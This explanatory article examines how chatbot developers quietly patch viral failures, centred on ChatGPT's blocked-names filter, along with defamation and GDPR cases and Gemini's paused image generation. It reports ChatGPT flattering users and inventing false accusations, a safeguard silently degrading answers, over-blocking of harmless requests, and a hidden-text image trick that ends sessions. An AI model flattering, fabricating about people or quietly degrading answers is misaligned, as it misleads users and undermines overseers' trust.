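# Quiet fixes for viral chatbot failures and narrow output filters

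## What a narrow fix is and where it can be made

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all make mistakes, and occasionally a mistake becomes famous. Somebody posts a screenshot of an absurd answer, other people try the same question and get the same nonsense, and the press reports it. A few days or weeks later, the chatbot often answers the question sensibly. The developer seldom explains why, so outsiders have to guess whether engineers fixed the underlying weakness or only the example that embarrassed the company.

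A *viral failure* is a wrong, absurd or harmful answer that becomes widely known through social media or the press, and the *trigger prompt* is the exact question or request that produced it. A *variant* differs from the trigger prompt in wording or detail but tests the same ability. For example, after ChatGPT began counting the r's in "strawberry" correctly, it still got "cranberry" wrong, according to 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’*. The *failure class* is the set of all prompts on which a system goes wrong for the same reason. Nobody has a full list of these prompts, so testers can only sample the class by writing variants and trying them.

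A *narrow fix* corrects the trigger prompt and little else in its failure class, while a *general fix* corrects most of the class, including variants nobody has published. The terms describe how much a change corrects, regardless of intent, so engineers who try to repair a whole class may still produce a narrow fix. A *quiet fix* is a change whose maker publishes no statement of what changed, and it can be narrow or general. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a wider term, "silent update", for any undisclosed change that materially affects what users see, whether or not it repairs anything.

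### The parts of a chatbot product

The model is one of several components in a chatbot product, and a developer can make a repair in any of them. People say "the model" when they mean the whole product.

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns a text into probabilities for the next word. Developers set the weights in stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these stages for ChatGPT. Engineers start from a base model that already predicts text well and train it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. A fix to the weights requires new examples or different reward signals, then another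 round of training and tests, which is slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year.

Training is also the layer where the reach of a fix is hardest to predict. The same weights produce every answer, so a correction can spread to variants nobody wrote down, including answers nobody wanted to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. As training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without that personality as in answers produced with it. Users would see the change in the answers but not its cause.

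The *system prompt* is a long text of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It covers matters such as tone, formatting, forbidden topics and today's date, and a company can change it without retraining the model. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on the Sunday night, two days after the rollout finished. On the Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Longer-term repairs were still in progress when the company published its account that Friday. The old prompt had included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference, according to a comparison by the programmer Simon Willison, who worked from copies that a user had extracted from ChatGPT (Willison, 2025).

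A *stopgap instruction* is a line added to the system prompt to suppress one known fault until the next retraining. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, gives a recent example, a sentence telling Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He guesses that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late. OpenAI also found the cause of the goblins too late, after it had begun training GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. Breunig (2025) compared the prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.0 and found that every such line in the first was gone from the second, yet the newer model still got an old trick question right. He infers that training had made the lines unnecessary, which is plausible, but one question is weak evidence for a whole list of repairs.

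A model may apply a line in its system prompt to cases the line's author never mentioned. Such a line can also do damage. Breunig thinks an older rule against bullet points partly explains why Claude Fable 5 packed bullet-like fragments into dense paragraphs. But the line works only in the product whose system prompt includes it. Outside programmers usually reach the same model through an API, an interface for sending it text directly, which doesn't include the chatbot's system prompt.

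Users normally cannot see the system prompt either. Anthropic is unusual in publishing its prompts and their history, and Willison (2026) keeps a record of the changes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The prompt of Claude Opus 4, for instance, changed twice without a new version number. He found, however, that the published text leaves out blocks Anthropic adds for particular features.

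The product also contains tools, such as web search, and sometimes a *router*, which chooses the model that will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. A developer could fix an embarrassing answer to a riddle by sending the riddle and similar questions to a slower model that reasons at length, without changing either model. The fix would apply to whichever questions the router classified as similar, and the user might notice a longer wait.

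A chatbot's tools can cause a viral failure on their own. In 2025, when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name from a viral meme about Grok. According to xAI's statement, quoted by Willison, the company changed the system prompt and posted the new text publicly. The failure came from the search tool, but xAI made the fix in the system prompt, and because it disclosed the change, this was not a quiet fix.

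An *output filter* is software outside the model that inspects the model's answer and can block, cut off or replace it. An input filter inspects what the user sends before it reaches the model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* documents a system that does both for customers of its cloud service. When an answer appears on screen piece by piece, the output filter can stop it partway through, leaving the user with an incomplete text.

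The simplest filter is a list of forbidden terms. Microsoft lets customers add entries of up to 128 characters, which usually take effect within five minutes. No other repair with a documented timetable is as fast, and it is hard to think of a narrower one, because an exact match misses every paraphrase of the unwanted content. It also catches harmless sentences that contain the term. Refusing harmless requests because they match a filter or rule is called *over-blocking*. A famous example is the filter that made ChatGPT break off at the name "David Mayer" in 2024. Ars Technica found in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that this filter did not affect answers through OpenAI's API.

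More elaborate filters are *classifiers*, small AI models trained to recognise a category of content. They cover much more than a word list does, but they take longer to correct. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. To loosen it, the company rewrote the rules that define the category, produced new training data from them, and retrained and retested the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this took several weeks and reduced diverted biology requests by about 85%.

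Developers decide how much of a fix users can see. Claude now shows a notice when it hands a request to another model, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Earlier in 2026, a safeguard in Fable 5 deliberately weakened its help with some requests about building advanced AI models, and users got no sign of it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company apologised and made the switch visible, according to WinBuzzer (2026). The episode shows that a developer can alter answers to a chosen set of prompts without users being able to tell.

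The bluntest fix is to withdraw a whole feature, as Google did in 2024 when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. This can be very quick, and it stops the trigger prompt and every variant that needs the feature. It also removes harmless uses, so users notice at once. The model still has the habit it learned in training. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more again.

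### Four explanations for a failure that disappears

Suppose a trigger prompt failed last month and gets a correct answer today. Either a narrow fix or a general fix would explain that. But the developer may not have fixed anything, and the new answer may be due to luck, a different model or different settings.

A chatbot's answer depends partly on luck. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, software draws one at random in proportion to them, and the process repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers a minute apart. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety, three times under each of four conditions, all within one week. Depending on the condition, up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers across the three runs.

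Turning down the randomness does not reliably remove this variation. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked several chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100, with the "temperature" setting, which controls randomness, at zero. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 Chat, refused to give a number in 6 of 20 identical runs and gave one in the other 14. Someone who tried it once and got a refusal could have wrongly reported a new safeguard. Filters can also be intermittent. In the system Microsoft documents, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow.

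The other innocent explanation is that a different system answered. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT in December 2026 gives free users one model and paying users a choice of several, and it may switch customers to another model when they reach a usage limit. After a filter diverts one request to a weaker model, Claude stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. In tests by Encarnación and colleagues, turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and the chat website and the API gave somewhat different results for nominally the same model.

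Scarso and colleagues found a much larger difference. In late October and early November 2025, the web version of Grok 4 gave their test claim scores from 10 to 92. About a week later, with no announced new version, it gave 70 to 75 almost every time, while the score through the API stayed at about 25 throughout. A tester who used only the API would have missed the change. This silent update wasn't a repair, since the web version now endorsed pseudo-science more consistently than before, but a quiet fix in the system prompt or in a filter would leave the same pattern.

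A model's name also doesn't establish which system answered. Abraham and Bucknall show that "deepseek-chat", the name under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers its model to programmers, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the seven companies they examined that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version of its model is behind the chatbot at a given moment. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had already found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

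### What repeated runs can settle

Telling these explanations apart takes repeated testing. Suppose a chatbot gets a viral riddle wrong in 70% of runs, and the developer changes nothing. If a thousand people each retry the riddle once, about 300 will get a correct answer and could post, in good faith, that the company has fixed the problem.

Repeating the question quickly makes luck an unlikely explanation for correct answers. The unchanged chatbot, which fails 70% of the time, would answer correctly three times in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and twenty times in a row practically never. So a tester who sees 20 correct answers out of 20 can be confident that the failure rate is no longer 70%.

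It need not be zero, though. Call the true failure rate *p*. The probability of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, and the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a chatbot that fails on one try in seven could pass the test. When no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. These figures assume that every run is a fresh conversation with the same system. Some rules are less demanding. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) counts a small model's answer to a multiple-choice question as consistent if at least 9 of 10 repetitions agree, though a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

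Repeating the trigger prompt can show that something is different. It cannot show how far the difference reaches, and for that the tester needs variants. Say the tester writes 20 of them, asks each one once, and gets 9 correct answers. The *variant gap* is the success rate on the trigger prompt minus the success rate on matched variants:

20/20 − 9/20 = 100% − 45% = 55 percentage points

Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size. If the trigger prompt and the variants were equally easy, all 11 wrong answers would come from the variants in only about one of every 14,000 such tests. The size of the gap is less certain because the samples are small, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 74 points.

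A large gap suggests a narrow fix, because a general fix should have lifted the variants as well. It falls short of proof because the variants may have been harder all along. Models are sensitive to wording even when nobody has patched anything. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested multiple-choice questions in six wordings each, the original and five paraphrases, and in 15% to 30% of cases a model chose at least two different answers. What the tester lacks is the pair of success rates from before the change. Here are three invented histories that all end in the same 55-point gap:

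| Trigger prompt, before → after | Variants, before → after | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 100% | 45% → 45% | A narrow fix |
| 30% → 100% | 5% → 45% | A repair that reached a good part of the failure class, whose other members were harder from the start |
| 95% → 100% | 45% → 45% | Probably no fix; the famous screenshot came from an unlucky run, another model or other settings |

The choice of prompts can bias the result in either direction. A trigger prompt becomes famous because it fails, so before any repair it is probably one of the worst wordings in its class, and ordinary variants should do better. If the trigger prompt does much better than its variants after a repair, that is more suspicious than wording effects alone would suggest. But people who reply to a company's announcement with counterexamples post only the ones that failed. A fair test chooses its variants before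 anyone has seen the answers.

Results from before a fix are rare because hardly anyone tests variants of a question until it is famous, and by then the fix may be in place. Sometimes a tester can use an older version of the model through the API, where all nine developers in the survey by Abraham and Bucknall offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. But this recovers only the old weights, without the system prompt, routing and filters the chatbot used with them, and a quiet fix may have been made in any of those.

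## The names ChatGPT refused to write

In early 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned that ChatGPT was producing the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. Hood threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. About a month after Hood's threat, a reader began commenting on the technology blog Techdirt that ChatGPT broke down on the name "Brian Hood". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* recalls those comments, which seem to be the earliest public report of a blocked name.

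Few people noticed until late November 2024, when someone on Reddit asked why ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". Over the following weekend, thousands of people heard about the puzzle and tried to trick the chatbot into writing the name. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat, even if the name came up in the middle of a long conversation about something else. Users then searched for other names with the same effect and found five, including Hood's.

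One of the blocked names belonged to Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University. In 2023 ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that his name had produced errors for more than a year and that OpenAI never contacted him. The table lists the six blocked names, along with Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI.

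| Name | Known history with ChatGPT | Status in early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened to sue in 2023 over a false bribery story | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote in 2023 about a false harassment story; did not sue | Blocked |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Explained on social media in 2023 how to demand deletion of one's data | Blocked |
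| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | No known complaint; did not ask for a block | Blocked |
| David Faber, television news anchor | No known complaint | Blocked |
| David Mayer, which one is unclear | No known complaint | Released |
| Mark Walters, radio host | Sued in 2023 over a false embezzlement story | Never found blocked |

ChatGPT could write Mayer's name again within days. Techdirt found the name working on Monday, 2 December, and Ars Technica noticed the same thing just before publishing its article. Entrepreneur then asked ChatGPT about all six people. ChatGPT answered the Mayer question by saying that many people have that name and asking which one the user meant, while the other five names still produced the error.

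Nobody appears to have published a test of the five names in 2026, so it is unknown whether any of them is still blocked. The latest published test is from April 2025 and covers only one of them. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, asked ChatGPT several times who Jonathan Turley was and got the same error message each time, while a question about Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, got a full answer. The group has an interest in finding censorship, but its test is easy to repeat and the result matches what others saw in December 2024. Turley's name therefore stayed blocked for at least four months after the press reported it, whereas Mayer's, which drew far more attention, was unblocked in about a week.

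### How observers located the filter

OpenAI published no description of the mechanism, so outsiders inferred it from ChatGPT's behavior. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that ChatGPT would start to answer "Who is David Mayer?", stop partway, and erase what it had written before showing the error. The erasure was the most telling clue because a language model can only add words, so some other software must have removed them from the screen.

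The error message was also identical for every name and every kind of question. When a model declines a request because of its training, the wording normally varies with the request, and the model may offer an alternative. A fixed sentence followed by the end of the chat looks more like the result of a simple rule. The Wall Street Journal compared it to old-fashioned programming, in which the program deletes the answer and prints the message if the name appears.

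Another clue shows that the rule applied to the model's output. 404 Media reports that the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request doesn't contain the forbidden name, so a filter that only searched the user's message for it would have let the request through. The name first appears in the model's reply. An input filter may also have existed, since typing the name was enough to cause the error, but an output filter alone could explain that, because a chatbot asked about a person will usually repeat the person's name.

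As the previous section mentioned, the names worked through OpenAI's API, and Ars Technica found that they also worked in the Playground, OpenAI's test site for developers. The models available there could therefore write "David Mayer", which again shows that the obstacle was in the consumer product.

Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and researchers had earlier found a few "glitch tokens", odd strings that made models behave erratically. In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer?*, a participant suggested that Mayer's name was one of these, which would have meant the fault was inside the model. Others objected that glitch tokens had never caused this particular error message, and that a first name and surname separated by a space would normally be separate tokens. Both objections are good, and a glitch token would also have caused trouble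 through the API.

ChatGPT could not reliably explain the refusals itself. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* quotes a reply that attributed them to "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", along with a possible filtering problem. These explanations sounded confident but were guesses, because the model had no access to the filter, which acted on its answers after it wrote them.

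### What OpenAI confirmed and what reporters inferred

OpenAI's spokesman Metin Parlak first said that the company did not comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy (The New York Times, *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). On Tuesday, 3 December, OpenAI made a second statement, specifically about Mayer, saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. OpenAI added that it was working on a fix, although reporters had already seen the name appear by then. A spokesman later confirmed that the glitch was gone.

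In these statements, OpenAI confirmed that it has a tool that can stop a name from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, that it uses the tool for privacy, and that Mayer's name should not have triggered it. OpenAI did not explain how a name gets onto the list, how many names are on it or when the practice began, and it did not mention the other five people. It also did not say whether it had repaired whatever flagged Mayer or had only deleted one entry. Unblocking Mayer's name was therefore close to a quiet fix, despite the public statement, because anyone who shares a name with another wrongly flagged person cannot tell whether the error could recur.

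Reporters offered a plausible theory where facts were missing, and two of them argued about how much they knew. The headline of Benj Edwards's Ars Technica article claimed that the reason the names stopped ChatGPT was known. Techdirt called that claim false and said his article offered the same speculation as everyone else's. Edwards replied in the comments on Techdirt's post that the names were in a hard-coded filter, which had originated in April 2023 after the settlement with Hood and existed to prevent false statements about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed any of this.

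Edwards makes the stronger case about the mechanism, but he inferred the motive. He was more careful in his article than in his comment, writing that the first such filter "possibly" appeared in April 2023 and that the other names were "likely" blocked because of complaints. OpenAI's failure to object is weak support for his explanation, since the company was refusing to discuss individual cases with anyone. Techdirt was hardly more cautious. It said in its headline that the blocks were there to avoid nuisance threats, and it suggested that OpenAI had blocked Scorza's name because he had asked for his data to be deleted.

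The theory fits Hood very well, and Turley and Scorza fairly well, but it doesn't explain Faber or Zittrain. Zittrain told The New York Times that he had noticed the quirk earlier and didn't know the reason. The theory also doesn't explain why Walters, who had actually gone to court, wasn't blocked when Ars Technica tried his name. 404 Media tested a rival idea, that the block had to do with The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain. The site tried the names of other writers cited in the suit and got no errors.

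Some users suspected that the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild was behind the block on "David Mayer". He said he had made no request, and ChatGPT could write "David de Rothschild". A more likely candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023, aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the professor's name as an alias, and the mix-up had disrupted his travel, payments and letters for years. OpenAI would not say whether he was the reason for the block.

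### What a blocked name catches and what it misses

A filter that searches for a string of letters cannot tell which person the letters refer to, so it blocks too much. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 people are called Maria Keller, and one of them has complained about a false story. Without the filter, ChatGPT would write the name in 10,000 answers a month. Of these, 500 would be about the woman who complained, including 10 that contain a damaging falsehood about her. Assume for simplicity that everything else is accurate.

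Blocking the name stops all 10 false answers, but it also stops 9,990 harmless ones, including 9,500 about other people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list with a David Mayer on it. The filter would end the chat even though the teacher isn't asking for any facts about him.

The same filter does little to reduce damaging falsehoods about people overall. If ChatGPT writes 100 million answers a month that mention a named person, and one in 10,000 contains a damaging falsehood, it produces 10,000 false answers a month. Blocking five names like Maria Keller's would prevent 50 of those, or 0.5%, but would also block 49,950 harmless answers.

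A longer list would block more false stories, but OpenAI can add a name only after somebody reports it, so the list cannot prevent the first false story about anyone. If the false answers are spread thinly over thousands of people, most of those people will never see what ChatGPT wrote about them and so cannot report it. The list can also miss a story about a listed person, such as one that identifies the mayor only by his office.

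ChatGPT sometimes invents damaging facts about real people. Blocking a name prevents this almost perfectly for the person named, but doesn't address the problem for other names. Blocks also create a security risk, because an attacker can end another person's session by hiding a blocked name in faint type inside an image, as the engineer Riley Goodside demonstrated with "David Mayer".

### The case for blocking names

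The filter was crude and had these drawbacks, but OpenAI could put it in place within the 28 days Hood had given the company. Changing what the model was likely to write about him would have required more training, and the story might still have returned in another form.

OpenAI has argued in court that it has no reliable alternative. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in the Walters case, relies on an expert, Jules White, who considers it "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every way a model might produce such errors. White also says that checking the factual accuracy of answers as the model writes them is not technically feasible, and that any attempt would take away the speed that makes the product useful. White is OpenAI's own expert, and the company had good reason to present the problem as insoluble, but nobody in these disputes has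 pointed to a method that guarantees true statements about a person. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* likewise says that a developer can forbid certain answers or topics but cannot delete the underlying data afterwards.

US defamation law gives OpenAI a reason to treat people who complain differently from everyone else. A public figure who sues for defamation has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In its brief, OpenAI stresses that no employee knew of the false answer about Walters before a user saw it. After a complaint like Hood's, the company could no longer say this if ChatGPT repeated the false claim. That could explain why OpenAI blocked the names of the people who complained loudest, but this is only conjecture, and Walters's case again doesn't fit it well. OpenAI learned of his case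 from the lawsuit in 2023 and, as far as Ars Technica could tell, still did not block his name.

OpenAI also risks fines in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*). Under OpenAI's privacy policy, people can ask for a correction, but the company may be unable to make one "in every instance". In that case, they can ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from ChatGPT's output. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) quotes this policy and explains that a system can check for an approved removal request before it writes about a person. A block may be the right remedy for someone who has a rare name and doesn't want to appear in a chatbot's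 answers.

### The case against

Turley had no such wish. He complains that OpenAI fixed the error by blocking his name altogether. A person with a public career loses something when a widely used reference tool cannot mention him, and Turley got no notice, explanation or way to appeal. He asks whether people should have a "positive right to be known" alongside the right to be forgotten, though he admits that American law has no precedent for one. Users lose too, since anyone researching Hood's actual role as a whistleblower would have got an error message.

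OpenAI has made this last argument itself. In 2024 a public figure asked the company to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date of birth for him. According to Christakis, OpenAI replied that the only way to do this was to block all information about him, which would violate the company's freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed. This position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the blocks on Hood, Turley and Faber, who are also public figures, unless OpenAI considers a damaging accusation much more serious than a wrong birthday. It may well do so, and it would be right to, but it has never published such a rule.

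Techdirt objects that the method doesn't scale. Blocking the names of people who threaten to sue may be the cheapest response for a company, but it rewards threats, and a list long enough to protect everybody would make the chatbot useless for any question about people. Techdirt would put the liability on users who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them. This would remove the pressure to block names but do little for someone whose neighbour or employer believes a false answer without publishing it.

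A more precise filter could reduce the damage on both sides. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that developers need a way to distinguish people who share a name. Christakis describes a classifier that estimates whether a question concerns a private individual, in which case the chatbot declines to answer. This would protect people who have never complained, which a list of names cannot do. Christakis also thinks that filters may eventually be able to remove one false claim about a person and leave the rest of the answer intact. OpenAI had told its complainant in 2024 that it could not do this.

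### False claims about other people

The next well-documented case of an invented accusation came within weeks of OpenAI's settlement with Hood, which suggests that the settlement had not led to a general fix. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about gun rights, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. In a new conversation he gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. It first replied that it had no access to the internet, but later in the same conversation it produced a summary in which the defendant was Riehl's friend Mark Walters, accused of defrauding the group and embezzling its money.

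In the two conversations, ChatGPT did the task correctly when it had the text and invented an answer when it didn't. Any name could have appeared in the invented answer, and a filter on "Brian Hood" doesn't prevent that. According to OpenAI's brief, Riehl and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, and there is no evidence that it ever occurred again. A block on Walters' name is probably not the reason, since ChatGPT wrote his name in December 2024. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT could have generated many different answers and produced the false summary by chance, in which case OpenAI had no fixed sentence to find and remove.

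Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed his claim. As Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports, the judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl himself had not believed it. Walters had also argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would invent things. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reply that such a rule would impose strict liability (liability without fault) on any publisher that knows it can make mistakes. According to ABA Journal, the judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings to users and to expert opinion that the company led its industry in reducing errors. She also found that Walters had suffered no actual damage and could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked for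 a correction.

The ruling makes it less risky for OpenAI, at least in Georgia, to leave the general problem unsolved. But it relies heavily on the fact that one reader was sceptical and had the real document. OpenAI would have a harder case if a reader believed a false story and acted on it, or if OpenAI ignored a plaintiff's request for a correction. The second possibility may be one reason to keep blocking the names of people who complain.

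Complaints also continued in Europe. According to Christakis, a privacy researcher in Poland complained in September 2023 that OpenAI would not correct false information about him. In April 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed a complaint about a wrong date of birth. The complainant was presumably its founder, Max Schrems. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) says that OpenAI offered to block or filter answers to certain prompts, such as those containing the complainant's name, but could not do this without hiding everything else about him.

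The most serious case involves Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) announced a complaint on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025. Meta faced a similar claim in 2025, when the activist Robby Starbuck sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August.

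By the time Holmen complained, the murder story had stopped appearing. noyb attributes this to an update that made ChatGPT search the web when a user asks who somebody is. This fix is much broader than a name block because it helps with everyone who has a reliable page about them online. It should help least with private people like Holmen, since a search finds little about them. DLN News reports that a couple of later searches for his name brought up new fabrications, though none about killing his children. A few tries by a small outlet are thin evidence, but the results are what one would expect if the update had removed the famous falsehood and only part of its cause.

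These cases don't show how often ChatGPT invents accusations, because complaints reach the public when the falsehood is lurid or the victim knows a lawyer. The models have also improved a good deal since 2023, so invented accusations may now be much rarer per answer. But the cases do establish that ChatGPT kept inventing serious accusations about people who were not on the list, and that the improvement in Holmen's case came from a change in how the product finds facts, which had nothing to do with names.

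### What data protection law asks for

Defamation law mostly concerns what a reader saw and believed. The GDPR goes further by giving people rights over information about themselves whether or not it has harmed them. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. Article 15 entitles them to learn what data a company holds about them and where it came from. In noyb's view, OpenAI failed the 2024 complainant on all three, since it neither corrected the date nor told him anything about its sources.

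noyb therefore rejects the idea that hiding a false answer is enough. It argues that the law applies to data inside a company's systems just as it does to data shown to users, so a model that would still produce the murder story behind a filter remains in breach. It has asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to adjust the model through further training, and to consider a fine. OpenAI said that it was still reviewing Holmen's case and looking for ways to make its models more accurate, according to The Decoder. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

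Whether noyb is right depends on whether a model's weights contain personal data. The data protection authority in Hamburg argued in July 2024 that they don't, because training turns text into abstract numerical relationships that no longer refer to particular people, and the model creates each answer afresh. It concluded that a person's rights apply to the system's output and not to the model. Critics reply that a model that produces a correct birth date must contain it. The French authority and the joint body of German authorities prefer to judge case by case. Even Christakis, who finds Hamburg's approach sensible, doubts that all models are free of personal data.

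The British regulator proposed a different test, in which a model's purpose determines how accurate it must be. A model that invents storylines for games can attach fiction to real people, while one that summarises customers' complaints has to get the facts right. This test is hard to apply to ChatGPT because people use it for both kinds of task.

Under Hamburg's reading of the law, output filters would become a legitimate way to comply. Blocking a name might well satisfy someone who wants to be erased, but it would not satisfy a request for correction. The man with the wrong date of birth wanted ChatGPT to give the right date or answer "I don't know", and an error message does neither.

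## What developers say they changed

OpenAI said almost nothing about its list of blocked names. In a few other cases, developers have publicly explained a failure and how they fixed it. These accounts can settle points that outsiders could only guess at, such as which part of the product was at fault. But developers choose which failures to explain and how much to tell, and outsiders can check only some of what they say.

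### Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app. Users soon posted inaccurate pictures of historical figures, including founders of the United States and German soldiers of the Second World War drawn as people of several ethnicities. Others complained that Gemini refused to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

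Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and named two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. Second, the model had grown so cautious that it refused some harmless requests because it misread them as sensitive.

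This explanation usefully describes a class of failures, covering every request whose wording or historical setting determines who should be in the picture. A repair that covered only the American founders would clearly fall short. Raghavan is vaguer about the mechanism. "Tuning" could mean training a model further, or adding words to each request before it reached the image model, which was then Imagen 2. He also writes that the model became too cautious "over time". A released model's weights don't change by themselves, so somebody must have kept adjusting the product, before or after the launch, but he doesn't say how.

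Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature would return, and the pause lasted six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to 28 August. By then Google had a new image model, Imagen 3. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, the company had also made technical improvements, built better sets of test prompts and carried out red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad results. At first only paying subscribers could generate images of people, and only in English.

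Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any pictures of minors, or very gory, violent or sexual scenes. The rule on individuals was not entirely new, because Raghavan had listed depictions of real people among the things the original tuning was meant to prevent. If a tester asks for a photograph of George Washington, a refusal avoids a historical error but doesn't show whether the system has stopped changing people's ethnicity. A request for unnamed members of a historical group, such as soldiers in a particular army, is a better test.

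The announcement contains no scores from the new test prompts. Google changed the image model, the tuning and the tests over the same six months, so outsiders cannot tell which change was responsible for any improvement. They also lack a baseline, since the original feature generated images of people for only about three weeks. Google has since released newer image models, so if today's Gemini draws a medieval army correctly, that is only weak evidence about the 2024 repair.

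### The factuality tax

The same underlying conflict also arose outside Google. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what happens when a request for a historical picture also asks for diverse people. They could not test Gemini because of the pause, so they used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the openly available Stable Diffusion 2.0.

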